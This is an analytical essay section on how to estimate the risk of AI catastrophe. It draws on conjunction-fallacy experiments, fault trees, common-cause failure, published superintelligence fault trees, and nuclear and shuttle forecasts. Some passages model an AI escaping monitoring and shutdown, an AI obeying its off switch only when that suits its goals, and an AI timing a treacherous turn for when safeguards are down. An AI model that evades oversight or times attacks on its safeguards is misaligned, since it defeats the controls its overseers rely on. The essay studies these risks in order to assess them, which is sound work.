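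The landfill version is structured much like a chain of failures leading to catastrophe. An American survey sponsored by the Environmental Protection Agency had used two spinners this way, one for the risk of exposure to hazardous waste and one for the risk of death after exposure. If people misread three spinners in front of them, readers of a report on AI may well overestimate the combined probability from a list of accurate percentages, unless someone multiplies them for the reader. This supports Bentham's Bulldog's complaint that people often fail to multiply.

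### Linda and the forecasters

The best-known experiments on combinations of events used written descriptions instead of marbles. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) described a woman named Linda as 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She had studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice as a student, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. People then ranked eight statements about her by probability, including "Linda is a bank teller" and "Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement". The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

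The great majority ranked the second statement higher. Tversky and Kahneman tested undergraduates with no training in statistics, graduate and medical students who had taken at least one course, and doctoral students in decision science who had taken several advanced ones. They also used a similar problem about a dull man called Bill, who might be an accountant, a jazz player or both. In some tests the same people ranked both the combination and its less plausible part, and in others different people ranked each. The combination ranked higher in all twelve comparisons.

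Tversky and Kahneman thought this happens because people judge probability by resemblance. Linda sounds like a feminist and not like a bank teller, so adding "feminist" makes the description fit her better but less likely to be true. How easily examples come to mind can have a similar effect. They asked some people how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and asked others about seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. The median answers were 13.4 and 4.7, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth place.

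Critics attribute the conjunction fallacy to the wording of the statements. Someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" may take the first to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Collins, in *Debating the conjunction fallacy*, quotes two replies. First, even on that reading, the shorter statement should rank as more probable, because most bank tellers, including those who once demonstrated against nuclear power, probably aren't active feminists. Second, the effect persisted when each person saw only one of the statements and so had no contrast to prompt that reading.

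Bets avoid the problem of what people mean by "probable". In one experiment, people could win $25 if their chosen sequence of colours turned up in a series of rolls of a die. The LessWrong post *Conjunction Fallacy* explains that one sequence was another with an extra green roll at the start, so the longer one could win only if the shorter one did too. Many people still chose the longer one. Later experiments with bets and unambiguous "and" statements found the error as common as when people rated probabilities.

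Resemblance can't be the whole cause. When people were told only that a man named Ralph was 34, 41% still rated a combination as more likely than one of its parts, compared with 78% when they were given a suggestive description. The 1983 paper also explores ways of asking that help people resist the error, so no single rate applies to every question.

The test closest to the AI dispute took place at a forecasting congress in July 1982, with 115 professional analysts from industry, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, although its forecast required an extra event. The invasion provided a reason for the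 suspension, which made the story easier to believe. A detailed account of an AI takeover could seem more credible in the same way.

### Judging the whole and multiplying the parts

Psychologists find in these experiments that people rate combinations too high, while Yudkowsky and Soares warn of the multiple-stage fallacy, in which multiplying stages gives totals that are too low. The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. Bar-Hillel's participants judged a run of seven draws as a whole, without calculating its probability. Carlsmith and Bentham's Bulldog estimated each step and multiplied, so a tendency to overrate combinations doesn't mean their totals are too high. The risk in their method is that the estimates for individual steps are wrong.

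Suppose an outcome requires four steps, and the correct probabilities are 60% for the first, 80% for the second given the first, then 90% and 90% for the others given the steps before them. The outcome then has a probability of 39%. Someone who judges it as a whole starts at 60%, adjusts down too little and says 50%. When the same person estimates each step in turn, they don't adjust enough for the assumption that the earlier steps have happened, and they say 60%, 65%, 70% and 70%. Those estimates multiply to 19%, which is too low.

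People could make both mistakes by adjusting too little. In the first task, they start from the probability of one step and don't lower it enough. In the second, they start from the probability they would give a later step today and don't raise it enough to account for the earlier steps having happened. The marble and spinner experiments tested only the first kind of adjustment. Each draw or spin was independent of the earlier ones, so the results aren't evidence about how well people handle a shared cause.

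#### How good the separate estimates are

The multiple-stage fallacy also includes giving every stage a middling probability. Tversky and Kahneman reported some evidence of this tendency in a 1974 paper. One group named values for 24 quantities, such as the air distance from New Delhi to Peking, so that the odds were nine to one against the true figure lying beyond each value. A second group saw the first group's median values and stated the odds directly. They should also have said nine to one, but their median answer was three to one. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people asked for odds may start from 50–50.

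That difference would matter a great deal in a chain. Six steps at 90% (nine to one) multiply to 53%, and six at 75% (three to one) multiply to 18%. Tversky and Kahneman compared the first group's odds with the true quantities and found the odds too extreme, so the second group's milder odds were at least a move in the right direction.

Other experiments found that people who do give extreme probabilities are usually overconfident. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes one in which 66 people chose the more common of two causes of death and gave the odds that they were right. They were right 73% of the time when they gave odds of 100 to 1, and 90% of the time when they gave odds of a million to one or more. Another group first heard a 20-minute lecture on probability and odds, and the researchers urged them to give odds that matched how often they were right.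 They still gave odds of at least 50 to 1 on about a third of the questions, and only 83% of those answers were correct.

Experts can do badly too. Slovic and colleagues report that seven internationally known engineers predicted the height at which an embankment would cause its clay foundation to fail, and each gave a range they thought had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the ranges contained it. If their errors were independent, seven well-calibrated experts would all miss only once in 128 times. But the engineers were all judging the same clay, so a single surprising property could have misled them all.

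This evidence complicates Soares's advice that later conditional probabilities should become very extreme. The arithmetic is right if the earlier steps settle the later ones, but someone who raises every step to 99% to avoid the multiple-stage fallacy may have replaced hedging with overconfidence. The quiz results suggest asking what evidence justifies 99% instead of 90%, although a two-choice quiz on causes of death can't show how often a 99% claim about AI would be wrong.

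### What people miss when a list is incomplete

Another problem with long lists is how much probability to leave for whatever isn't on them. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of the reasons a car might not start. The full diagram had six named branches, such as the battery and the ignition system, and a seventh for all other problems. People estimated how many of every 100 starting failures each branch caused.

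Some saw a version with three of the named branches missing. The instructions warned them that the categories probably didn't cover every possibility. If they had allowed for what was missing, they would have moved the whole share of the missing branches into "all other problems". Slovic and colleagues give the results:

| Group and missing branches | "Other" in the full diagram | "Other" in the shortened one | What it should have been |
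|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Ninety-three students saw the full diagram, and 29 and 26 saw the two shortened ones. The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average. Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. The mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "other", still less than half, but students who saw the same shortened diagram moved only about 16%. Knowing about cars seems to have helped, though the difference is uncertain with only 13 and 16 mechanics in the two groups.

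A second study repeated the result. It also found that people who saw a shortened diagram gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start, which matters more for estimates of total risk. They had largely left the missing causes out of their estimates instead of counting them under another heading.

The same error could lead people to underestimate the risk of AI catastrophe after reading a short list of routes to it, or the chance of survival after reading a short list of ways to survive. Carlsmith's allowance for scenarios outside his premises and the fifth survival story that Cappelen and colleagues accepted are both attempts to fill in an "other" branch. The experiment gives some reason to make such allowances larger than seems necessary at first. It doesn't show how large they should be, because the researchers knew which branches they had removed, whereas nobody knows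 which routes are missing from a list about AI.

Adding detail can distort judgment as well. Fischhoff and colleagues found that people judged a branch to be more important when it was split into two. Overlapping routes to catastrophe, such as those Harms names, may therefore seem more important when they are listed separately.

People also tend to overestimate rare dangers, which is a further problem for long lists. Slovic and colleagues describe a study in which students and members of the League of Women Voters estimated the yearly number of American deaths from various causes. They estimated 183 deaths from botulism, which killed about two people a year, and about 7,100 from strokes, which killed about 209,000. If people judge rare routes to catastrophe as they judged botulism, their estimates for a long list of tiny risks could add up to a total that is far too high, even though the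 list might also omit important routes.

#### Why the missing branches go unnoticed

In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, Russo and Kolzow (1994) examined three possible explanations. The first is availability: the missing causes don't come to mind. The second is ambiguity: it isn't clear where a cause belongs, so someone might count a fault in the starting system as a battery problem. The third is credibility: people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the important causes.

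The explanations have different remedies. If missing causes don't come to mind, readers of a list about AI should try to think of more routes before giving any numbers. If headings are ambiguous, the author should define each one clearly enough to show what it excludes. Trust in the author may be reasonable, because a careful expert's failure to mention a cause is some evidence that it's unimportant, at least for cars, whose usual faults experts know well. No expert has seen enough cases of superintelligence to deserve the same trust.

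### Whether splitting a forecast into steps helps

Fischhoff saw reasons both to split up an unlikely event and to leave it whole. People have little feel for the difference between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000, so it seems sensible to replace a very small probability with several larger ones that they understand better. But people are bad at combining probabilities, so it also seems sensible to ask them about the whole event. Splitting the event and combining the estimates with a calculator avoids both problems, as long as the separate estimates are good. This should work well for spinners, since people can see each black sector and each spin is independent.

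Forecasts about the world are harder, because every step after the first needs a conditional probability. The forecaster who defended Carlsmith's method said that breaking a possible war into steps usually lowers an overestimated risk. The estimate should fall if people had been overrating a vivid story, but it would also fall if they gave the later steps probabilities that were too low, so a lower estimate isn't necessarily more accurate. Only the outcomes of many such disputes could show which explanation is right.

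A direct test would use many questions about outcomes that each require several events and will be clearly settled within a year or two. Half the forecasters, assigned at random, would judge each outcome as a whole. The other half would estimate the probability of each step, assuming the earlier ones had happened, and a computer would multiply their estimates. Comparing both sets of forecasts with what happened would show which was more accurate and whether the multiplied probabilities were too low on average. Some questions would need steps that share a cause, since a test with only independent steps would leave out the main difficulty.

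None of the experiments on marbles, spinners, Linda or starting a car tested forecasts of catastrophe, and there are no past AI catastrophes to score such forecasts against. Even if experienced forecasters did better on ordinary questions by splitting them into steps, it would still be a matter of judgment whether they could imagine the later stages of an AI takeover as accurately as those of an election or a border dispute.

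## Fault trees and block diagrams: how engineers model failure

Engineers often have to estimate the chance of an accident that has never happened. They can do this for a machine because they know how its parts fit together and have records of how often each part fails. One method uses a fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to its causes. Bell Telephone Laboratories first used one in 1962 to study the launch controls of the Minuteman missile, according to lecture slides by Rausand (2005). Nuclear engineers later adopted the method, most famously in a 1975 study of reactor accidents. According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (2002), an early calculation gave an unacceptably low chance of mission success, which discouraged the agency from doing such calculations until after the Challenger space shuttle accident in 1986.

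### Building a fault tree

Take a hospital operating theatre that runs on mains electricity and has an emergency generator. If the mains fails, an automatic switch has to connect the generator. The analyst starts with the top event, which is the accident ("the theatre loses power"), and asks what would directly cause it. Both the mains and the backup have to fail, so an AND gate joins these two failures below the top event. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start or the switch sticks, so an OR gate joins those two failures. The analyst stops there, so the failures of the mains, generator and switch are the basic events. Ideally, each basic event has happened often enough for people to know its probability.

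Suppose there is a 1% chance that the mains fails during an operation, a 5% chance that the generator doesn't start and a 2% chance that the switch sticks, all independently. Working up from the bottom:

$$P(\text{backup fails}) = 1 - 0.95 \times 0.98 = 0.069$$

$$P(\text{theatre loses power}) = 0.01 \times 0.069 = 0.00069$$

That is about 1 in 1,450.

A cut set is a group of basic events that together cause the top event. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines a cut set as minimal if no smaller group within it would be enough. The theatre has two minimal cut sets: mains and generator, and mains and switch. The failure of all three parts also cuts the power, but that cut set isn't minimal because the mains and either of the other two would be enough.

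Analysts can reduce any fault tree of this kind to its minimal cut sets. They join the events within each set with AND and join the sets with OR, as the trade site Reliabilityweb explains. The result is the disjunctive normal form that came up in the LessWrong argument of 2011. Engineers use it to find cut sets with few events, especially those with only one, because that single failure is enough to cause the accident. They don't use it to decide whether an accident is conjunctive or disjunctive.

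### The same system as a block diagram

A reliability block diagram shows what has to work instead of what has to fail. Each part is a block, and the system works if there is an unbroken path of working blocks across the diagram. Parts in series must all work, while only one of the parts in parallel has to. In the operating theatre, the switch and generator are in series, and that pair is in parallel with the mains. The chance that the theatre keeps its power is 1 − 0.01 × 0.069, or 99.931%, which matches the result from the fault tree.

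By De Morgan's laws, a series of blocks corresponds to an OR gate in a fault tree, and parallel blocks correspond to an AND gate. With three independent parts that each fail 10% of the time, the arrangement makes a large difference:

| Arrangement | The system works if | Gate in the fault tree | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series | all three parts work | OR | 27.1% |
| Parallel | at least one part works | AND | 0.1% |

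Read literally, Soares's sixteen conditions for survival are in series, so the failure of any one is a minimal cut set. But he accepts that some conditions could make up for others, which would put those in parallel. The four barriers that Cappelen and colleagues describe are in parallel, but one of them, a ban, needs several successes in series. Both arguments therefore combine series and parallel parts.

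### A small tree for AI

Suppose there are two routes to catastrophe. In the first, terrorists ask an AI system to help them make a pandemic virus. They succeed only if the system doesn't refuse, the company that makes the genetic material doesn't notice anything suspicious, and health authorities can't contain the outbreak. In the second, an AI system tries to escape its developer's control and has to get past monitoring, limits on its access to other computers, and an emergency shutdown.

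The fault tree has an OR gate at the top and an AND gate for each route. Assume that both attempts happen once and that every safeguard independently has a 10% chance of failing. Then

$$P(\text{one route succeeds}) = 0.1^3 = 0.001$$

$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = 1 - 0.999^2 \approx 0.002$$

A reader could call catastrophe in this tree disjunctive, because either route at the top is enough to cause it, or conjunctive, because three safeguards have to fail along one route. Each label correctly describes part of the tree, but neither is enough to work out the 0.2% risk.

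Adding a fourth safeguard of the same quality to the first route lowers the total to 0.11%. Further safeguards on that route can't bring the total below 0.1%, because the second route is unchanged. Adding a third route with only one safeguard raises the total from 0.2% to 10.2%. The number of routes therefore matters less than whether any of them is poorly guarded, and a well-guarded route doesn't offset the risk from a poorly guarded one.

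### When safeguards share a cause

So far we have assumed that the safeguards fail independently, but one event can disable several parts at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. *The Beta Factor Method*, a guide from the software company ReliaSoft, gives examples such as vibration, temperature, contaminants and improper maintenance. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, warn that these failures can cancel the benefit of having spare parts.

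The beta-factor model divides each part's failures into two kinds. A fraction β comes from a shared cause that disables every part in the group, and the rest are independent. If each of three safeguards fails with probability q, the chance that all three fail is approximately

$$P(\text{all three fail}) \approx \beta q + [(1-\beta)q]^3$$

Let q be 10% and β be 10%, so that a tenth of each safeguard's failures are shared. The shared cause then has a probability of 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, and each safeguard has a 9% chance of failing for its own reasons:

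$$0.01 + 0.09^3 = 0.01 + 0.000729 \approx 0.011$$

The risk is about 1.1%, eleven times the 0.1% for independent safeguards, and nearly all of it comes from the shared cause. Adding more safeguards that are vulnerable to the same cause barely helps:

| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | All of three safeguards fail | All of six safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
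| 10% | 1.1% | 1.0% |
| 50% | 5.0% | 5.0% |

PTC's *Common Cause Analysis*, another software guide, describes how to add a shared cause to a fault tree. The analyst replaces each part's basic event with an OR gate whose inputs are the part's own failure and the shared cause. The shared cause alone is then a minimal cut set for the group, which explains why it dominates the total.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) reserves the term "common cause failure events" for dependencies that the tree doesn't show explicitly. If engineers know that a flood would disable both the mains and the generator, they can draw the flood as a separate event, much as Carlsmith would make it a separate premise. The beta factor covers shared causes that nobody has specified, so it could help an estimator who suspects that the steps towards catastrophe are linked but can't say how.

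In the two-route tree, dependence between safeguards on the same route raises the total risk, but dependence between the routes lowers it. With a β of 10%, the total risk is about 2.1% if each route has its own shared cause, and about 1.1% if one cause disables all six safeguards at once. The second figure is lower because when one route leads to catastrophe, the other usually does too.

For pumps and valves, engineers estimate β from operating records or from checklists about design and maintenance. The 10% here is invented, so it isn't evidence about whether AI safeguards tend to fail together. There is some reason to suspect they do when a developer builds several from the same model.

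### Published trees for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI system that repeatedly improves itself. Six conditions have to hold:

1. A system can become superintelligent by improving itself.
2. People build a system capable of doing this, which they call a seed AI.
3. Attempts to contain it fail.
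4. People fail to make its goals safe.
5. It doesn't make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting unsafely.

AND gates connect these six, but the layers below contain alternatives. The seed AI could be a new design, a copy of a human brain running on a computer, or something else, so an OR gate joins them. Copying a brain requires scanning it, turning the scan into a digital model and running the model, so an AND gate joins those steps. For goal safety, Barrett and Baum list five types of failure, including making no attempt, relying on a mistaken theory and implementing a good theory badly.

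Barrett and Baum couldn't decide on two of the gates in their fault tree and labelled them "AND/OR?". One joins failures of four kinds of safety measure built into the system before it starts improving itself, such as giving it safe goals and making sure those goals stay the same. The gate is an AND if any one measure would be enough for safety, because all four would then have to fail. If safety needs all four, a single failure is enough and the gate is an OR. If each measure has an independent 50% chance of failing, the overall chance of failure is 6% with an AND gate and 94% with an OR gate. Drawing the tree doesn't settle which gate is right, which is the question Carlsmith put to Soares about his survival list. Barrett and Baum suggest assigning a probability to each version of the gate. At even odds, the overall chance of failure would be 50%, and nearly all the uncertainty would be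 about which gate is right.

Their account of containment is inconsistent in a similar way. They write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if people can't contain the resulting superintelligence, then restate this as requiring both failures. The second version fits their definition better, because either barrier alone would keep the system from gaining the power to dominate the world. If each barrier independently had a 50% chance of failing, the chance that containment fails would be 75% under the first version and 25% under the second.

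Their top event is also narrower than AI catastrophe as defined here. They assume that humanity's loss of control over its future isn't catastrophic by itself, so a superintelligence that ruled permanently but kindly wouldn't count. If it did count, some futures would be catastrophic even if the conditions about unsafe goals and deterrence weren't met.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities. *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence* (Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy, 2017) added some to show how the tree could represent a disagreement between Bostrom and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel. Goertzel expects people to catch an AI system behaving badly before it learns to deceive them. He also thinks that AI systems could learn human values without extraordinary difficulty, and that superintelligent minds may converge on similar values. Baum and colleagues expressed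 each position as a number, then weighted the two by how plausible they found each.

| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view | Weight on Bostrom's view | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% | 10% | 51% |
| People fail to make the goals safe | 90% | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| The system fails to make its own goals safe | 95% | 50% | 90% | 90.5% |
| **All three** | **51%** | **10%** | | **25%** |

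Baum and colleagues produced these figures with little effort as an illustration, and warn that some could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. The figures don't come from data, or from Bostrom or Goertzel. Baum and colleagues also set the other three conditions to 100% for convenience, although they think the creation of a seed AI is far from guaranteed. Setting that condition to 50% would lower the total from 25% to about 13%.

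The weighting also assumes that being right about one condition has no bearing on being right about the others, but a person's general understanding of AI is a shared cause of being right about each. Weighting Bostrom and Goertzel equally on each condition gives 26%. If they are instead equally likely to be the one who is right about all three conditions, the answer is the average of Bostrom's 51% and Goertzel's 10%, or about 31%.

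The tree is more useful for seeing how a safety measure can affect two branches. Baum and colleagues point out that isolating an AI system makes it easier to contain but may prevent it from learning human values. If isolation lowered the chance of containment failure from 51% to 40% but raised the chance of unsafe goals from 55% to 70%, the total risk would barely change.

### Newer proposals and their data

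More recent work mostly tries to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, the engineering practice of estimating how likely accidents are and how much harm they would do. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives an AI example of each standard diagram. The top event in its fault tree is an AI-enabled disinformation campaign destabilising a democratic election. The events below it include AI producing convincing fake media, people failing to detect the fakes, and recommendation algorithms spreading them.

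Touzet and colleagues' example closest to AI catastrophe is a bow-tie diagram, which puts a critical event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. Here the critical event is people losing effective control over a powerful AI agent. The causes include deceptive behaviour and rapid self-improvement, and the barriers against them include adversarial testing and limits on computing power. The consequences include resource acquisition by the system and global catastrophe, and the barriers against them include an internationally coordinated shutdown. The diagram shows that losing control of one system needn't lead to catastrophe, a distinction Carlsmith makes with his fourth and fifth premises. The examples are illustrations without probabilities, and Touzet and colleagues say that historical data are lacking and that realistic testing is intractable.

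Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, respond to the lack of data by using broad bands instead of exact probabilities. Assessors go through a system's abilities, its knowledge and what it can access, trace how each could lead to harm, and record their assumptions. For the likelihood of harmful misuse, Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a three-step chain, which Touzet and colleagues quote:

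$$P(\text{harm}) = P(\text{ability exists}) \times P(\text{misuse} \mid \text{ability}) \times P(\text{harm} \mid \text{misuse})$$

Testers can get evidence about the first factor by running the system, but the other two depend on what people and institutions do. Bands show the resulting uncertainty. If an assessor can say only that each factor lies between 1% and 10%, the product lies between one in a million and one in a thousand.

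The proposals with the most data behind them concern cyberattacks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method in SaferAI's *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) works. An analyst picks a type of attack and estimates how often people attempt it, how likely they are to complete every step, and how much damage they do. Historical records provide starting estimates for attacks made without AI. Experts then use an AI system's scores on tests of hacking ability to judge how much it would help with each step. Finally, a computer runs many simulations with different plausible values to produce a range for the expected damage per year.

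The attack records and test scores are real data, but how a test score relates to success in a real attack is still a matter of judgment. In some versions, language models replace the experts in estimating the danger of AI. The historical records are also limited, because databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't record whether AI was involved.

Jackson and colleagues compare this with a proposal that uses Bayesian networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each event depends on others. These can represent a shared cause directly, but they need many more numbers. An event that depends on five yes-or-no factors needs 32 conditional probabilities, and one that depends on ten needs 1,024. Most existing models avoid this problem by assuming that their inputs are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this assumption is rarely justified, since an AI system that is good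 at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it evade detection. Assuming independence could make an attack with several steps look much less likely than it is, judging by the beta-factor calculation.

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop whose participants thought many current methods may give only lower bounds on the risk, because they cover a small selection of scenarios. Critics found the same weakness in Carlsmith's premises, but it is more serious here because an official who sees a figure with a simulated range may take it for the total risk.

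### What failure rates leave out

A fault tree includes only the basic events that somebody thought of, and the experiment with the shortened car diagram showed how easily people overlook missing branches. Barrett and Baum add "other" branches throughout their tree, which avoids claiming that the list is complete but gives no guidance on what probability to assign them.

Standard fault trees also can't represent a failure that makes things better. Once a set of failures has caused the top event, adding more failures can't undo it. This is reasonable for the operating theatre. But if a limited AI disaster frightened governments into action, as Carlsmith expects, an early failure could prevent a later catastrophe. An event tree handles this better. It starts with an initial event and branches forwards in time, so the analyst can assign later safeguards a higher probability of working after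 a frightening accident than if there had been no accident.

The most serious problem is that an AI system may work against its safeguards, whereas a backup generator doesn't time its breakdowns to coincide with power cuts. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that component failure rates are not enough to assess a system that can discover and exploit new ways for things to fail. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), an analysis of how people could lose control of AI, includes the case of a system that obeys its off switch only when doing so doesn't interfere with its goals. A thousand successful tests of that switch would be much weaker evidence that it will work when needed than the same tests of an ordinary switch.

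Choosing the right moment can defeat safeguards even when their failure rates are accurate. Suppose each of three safeguards is out of action on a random 10% of days, independently of the others. A system that makes one attempt on a random day has a 0.1% chance of finding all three down. A system that can tell when they are down, and is willing to wait, needs only one such day. Over 1,000 days, the chance of getting one is

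$$1 - 0.999^{1000} \approx 0.63$$

The AND gate and the 10% are correct in both cases. But multiplying the three failure rates gives the risk from an attempt made at a random time, and a system capable of a treacherous turn wouldn't choose its time at random.

Burglars and hackers choose their moments too, so security engineers hire people to attack their defences instead of relying on failure rates. AI developers can likewise have people or other AI systems try to get past their safeguards. This shows how often those attackers succeed, but it is hard to know how well that rate would apply to a system more capable than any of them.

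## Past forecasts that tested both kinds of reasoning

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), which made fault trees famous, also produced a forecast that later events could test. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study, which took three years and involved about 60 people. His team wanted to know how likely a reactor's fuel was to overheat and melt. This had not happened in about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year), so they couldn't estimate the probability from past accidents.

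Rasmussen's team found two main kinds of route to a core melt. A pipe might burst and the emergency cooling then fail, or the plant might shut down for some ordinary reason, such as a power cut, and every system for removing the leftover heat then fail. The team used event trees to lay out thousands of such sequences and fault trees to estimate how often each safety system would fail. By adding up the sequences, they estimated one core melt in about 20,000 reactor-years, or a 1 in 200 chance each year for 100 reactors. They couldn't prove that the list was complete, but they thought it unlikely that they had missed an accident that would significantly change the total.

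### Reactors after 1975

Fuel melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, at Chernobyl in 1986 and at Fukushima in 2011. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, count these as three accidents in 15,080 reactor-years worldwide through 2012. That is about one per 5,000 reactor-years, four times the predicted rate. If the prediction had been right for every reactor, the chance of three or more accidents would have been about 4%.

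The size of the error depends on what one counts. The first two accidents came within about 4,000 reactor-years, a rate ten times the one predicted. At Fukushima, three reactors melted after a single tsunami disabled their emergency generators, a clear example of common-cause failure. Counting each of them separately raises the overall rate to one per 3,000 reactor-years. But the study covered only American water-cooled reactors, and Chernobyl's had a different design.

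Benjamin and colleagues attribute most of the error to omissions. At Three Mile Island, poor control-room instruments kept the operators from diagnosing the problem, which the study's estimate for the emergency cooling hadn't allowed for. At Chernobyl, operators took harmful actions of a kind that risk analysts didn't yet model. Only Fukushima came from a recognised risk, and counting it alone gives one accident in 15,000 reactor-years, close to the study's figure. Excluding the accidents that surprised people is a generous way to score a forecast, since it can improve any bad record. Still, the comparison suggests that the study's arithmetic was less of a problem than the causes of accidents it left out.

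NUREG-1150, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's later risk study of five plants, also says that experience had revealed dependencies between systems and common-mode failures that engineers hadn't fully recognised in 1975. But experience had also revealed new ways to recover from an accident, so not all of the omissions made the original estimate too low.

An earlier estimate, made without fault trees, was less accurate. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, officials polled experts in 1957 about an accident in which the cooling and the containment building both failed. The experts put its probability at around one in a million per reactor-year. Rasmussen's team gave about one in 100,000 for an accident that would force people to leave at least 20 square miles. Chernobyl and Fukushima both forced evacuations that large, so such accidents happened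 about 13 times as often as the team predicted and over 100 times as often as the experts' figure implied. The two estimates concern slightly different accidents, but multiplying the probabilities of individual failures seems to have worked better than polling experts.

The study still presented its results too confidently. A history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission says the summary's assurance "belied its underlying uncertainty". Critics attacked the calculations so strongly that the commission set up an outside review in 1977. The reviewers still considered fault trees and event trees the best available tool for such estimates if analysts had adequate data, according to the *TMI-2 Reports Summary*.

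### The space shuttle

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated the accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it at about 1 in 100.

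IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) traces the managers' figure to a 1985 safety analysis that put a fracture in the booster's casing or joints in a category defined as 1 in 100,000. The managers had not multiplied the failure rates of many backup systems to get it. NASA's chief engineer later told Congress that the number was "our design objective" and came from engineering judgment. Earlier consultants had found that similar solid-fuel rockets failed between 1 in 59 and 1 in 34 times. A committee overseeing their work decided that the shuttle's boosters were better than that, and told the consultants to assume a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 and then 1 in 10,000.

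The case is therefore poor evidence against multiplying the probabilities of stages, and better evidence of what happens when people replace an awkward failure rate with one they would like to be true. But the accident did involve a failed safeguard whose reliability a careless multiplication would overstate. The booster joint had two rubber seals, called O-rings, and hot gas burned through both on a launch day of record cold. If each seal failed independently once in 1,000 flights, both would fail together once in a million, but these failures were not independent because the seals shared a badly designed joint and were exposed to the same cold.

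The shuttle flew 135 times, and a second crew died when *Columbia* broke up in 2003. We can ask how likely two or more losses would be at different levels of risk:

| Chance of loss per flight | Chance of at least two losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | about 1 in 1.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 1 in 11,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 39% |

The middle row gives the pre-*Challenger* estimate of 1 in 10,000 that a NASA official remembered in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride*. The record fits the engineers' estimate far better than either version of the managers' estimate.

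The engineers may have been too optimistic about the early flights, though. *Shuttle Risk Progression* (Hamlin, 2011) recalculates the risk at each stage of the programme using what NASA had learned from 30 years of flights. Benjamin and colleagues give its result for the first flight as 1 in 12. *Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that gives 1 in 9 for the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for the next sixteen, the last of which was the flight that destroyed *Challenger*. At a risk of 1 in 10, NASA had only an 8% chance of completing the 24 earlier flights safely, so either it had been lucky or these figures are somewhat too high.

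NASA's managers treated that run of safe flights as evidence that the shuttle was safe. Engineers had found erosion in the O-rings after several flights, and officials argued that there was a "safety factor of three" because the damage had gone only a third of the way to the point of failure. Feynman objected that the designers hadn't expected any erosion, and compared the officials' reasoning to taking comfort from the first shot in Russian roulette. Hamlin found that the risk barely fell over the first 25 flights, because nobody had dealt with its main causes, and that it fell substantially only after the two accidents.

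Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed risk analysis just before the *Challenger* disaster would have understated the danger by a factor of about five. If the true risk was 1 in 10, the analysis would have put it at about 1 in 50. That is a serious error, but NASA's managers understated the risk by a factor of 10,000.

#### The opposite error with Apollo

An early calculation for the Apollo programme discouraged NASA from estimating risks this way. General Electric put the chance of landing a man on the moon and returning him safely below 5%, and IEEE Spectrum reports that NASA's administrator feared the number would do "irreparable harm" if it became public. Six of the seven missions that later set out to land on the moon succeeded, and all seven crews returned safely.

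This is the closest case to Soares's list of conditions for survival, because a moon landing also needs many things to go right. As with Simplicia's twenty-four requirements, small errors in the estimated reliability of each part can greatly change the estimate for the whole. With 1,000 independent parts, the chance that they all work is 5% if each is 99.7% reliable and 90% if each is 99.99% reliable.

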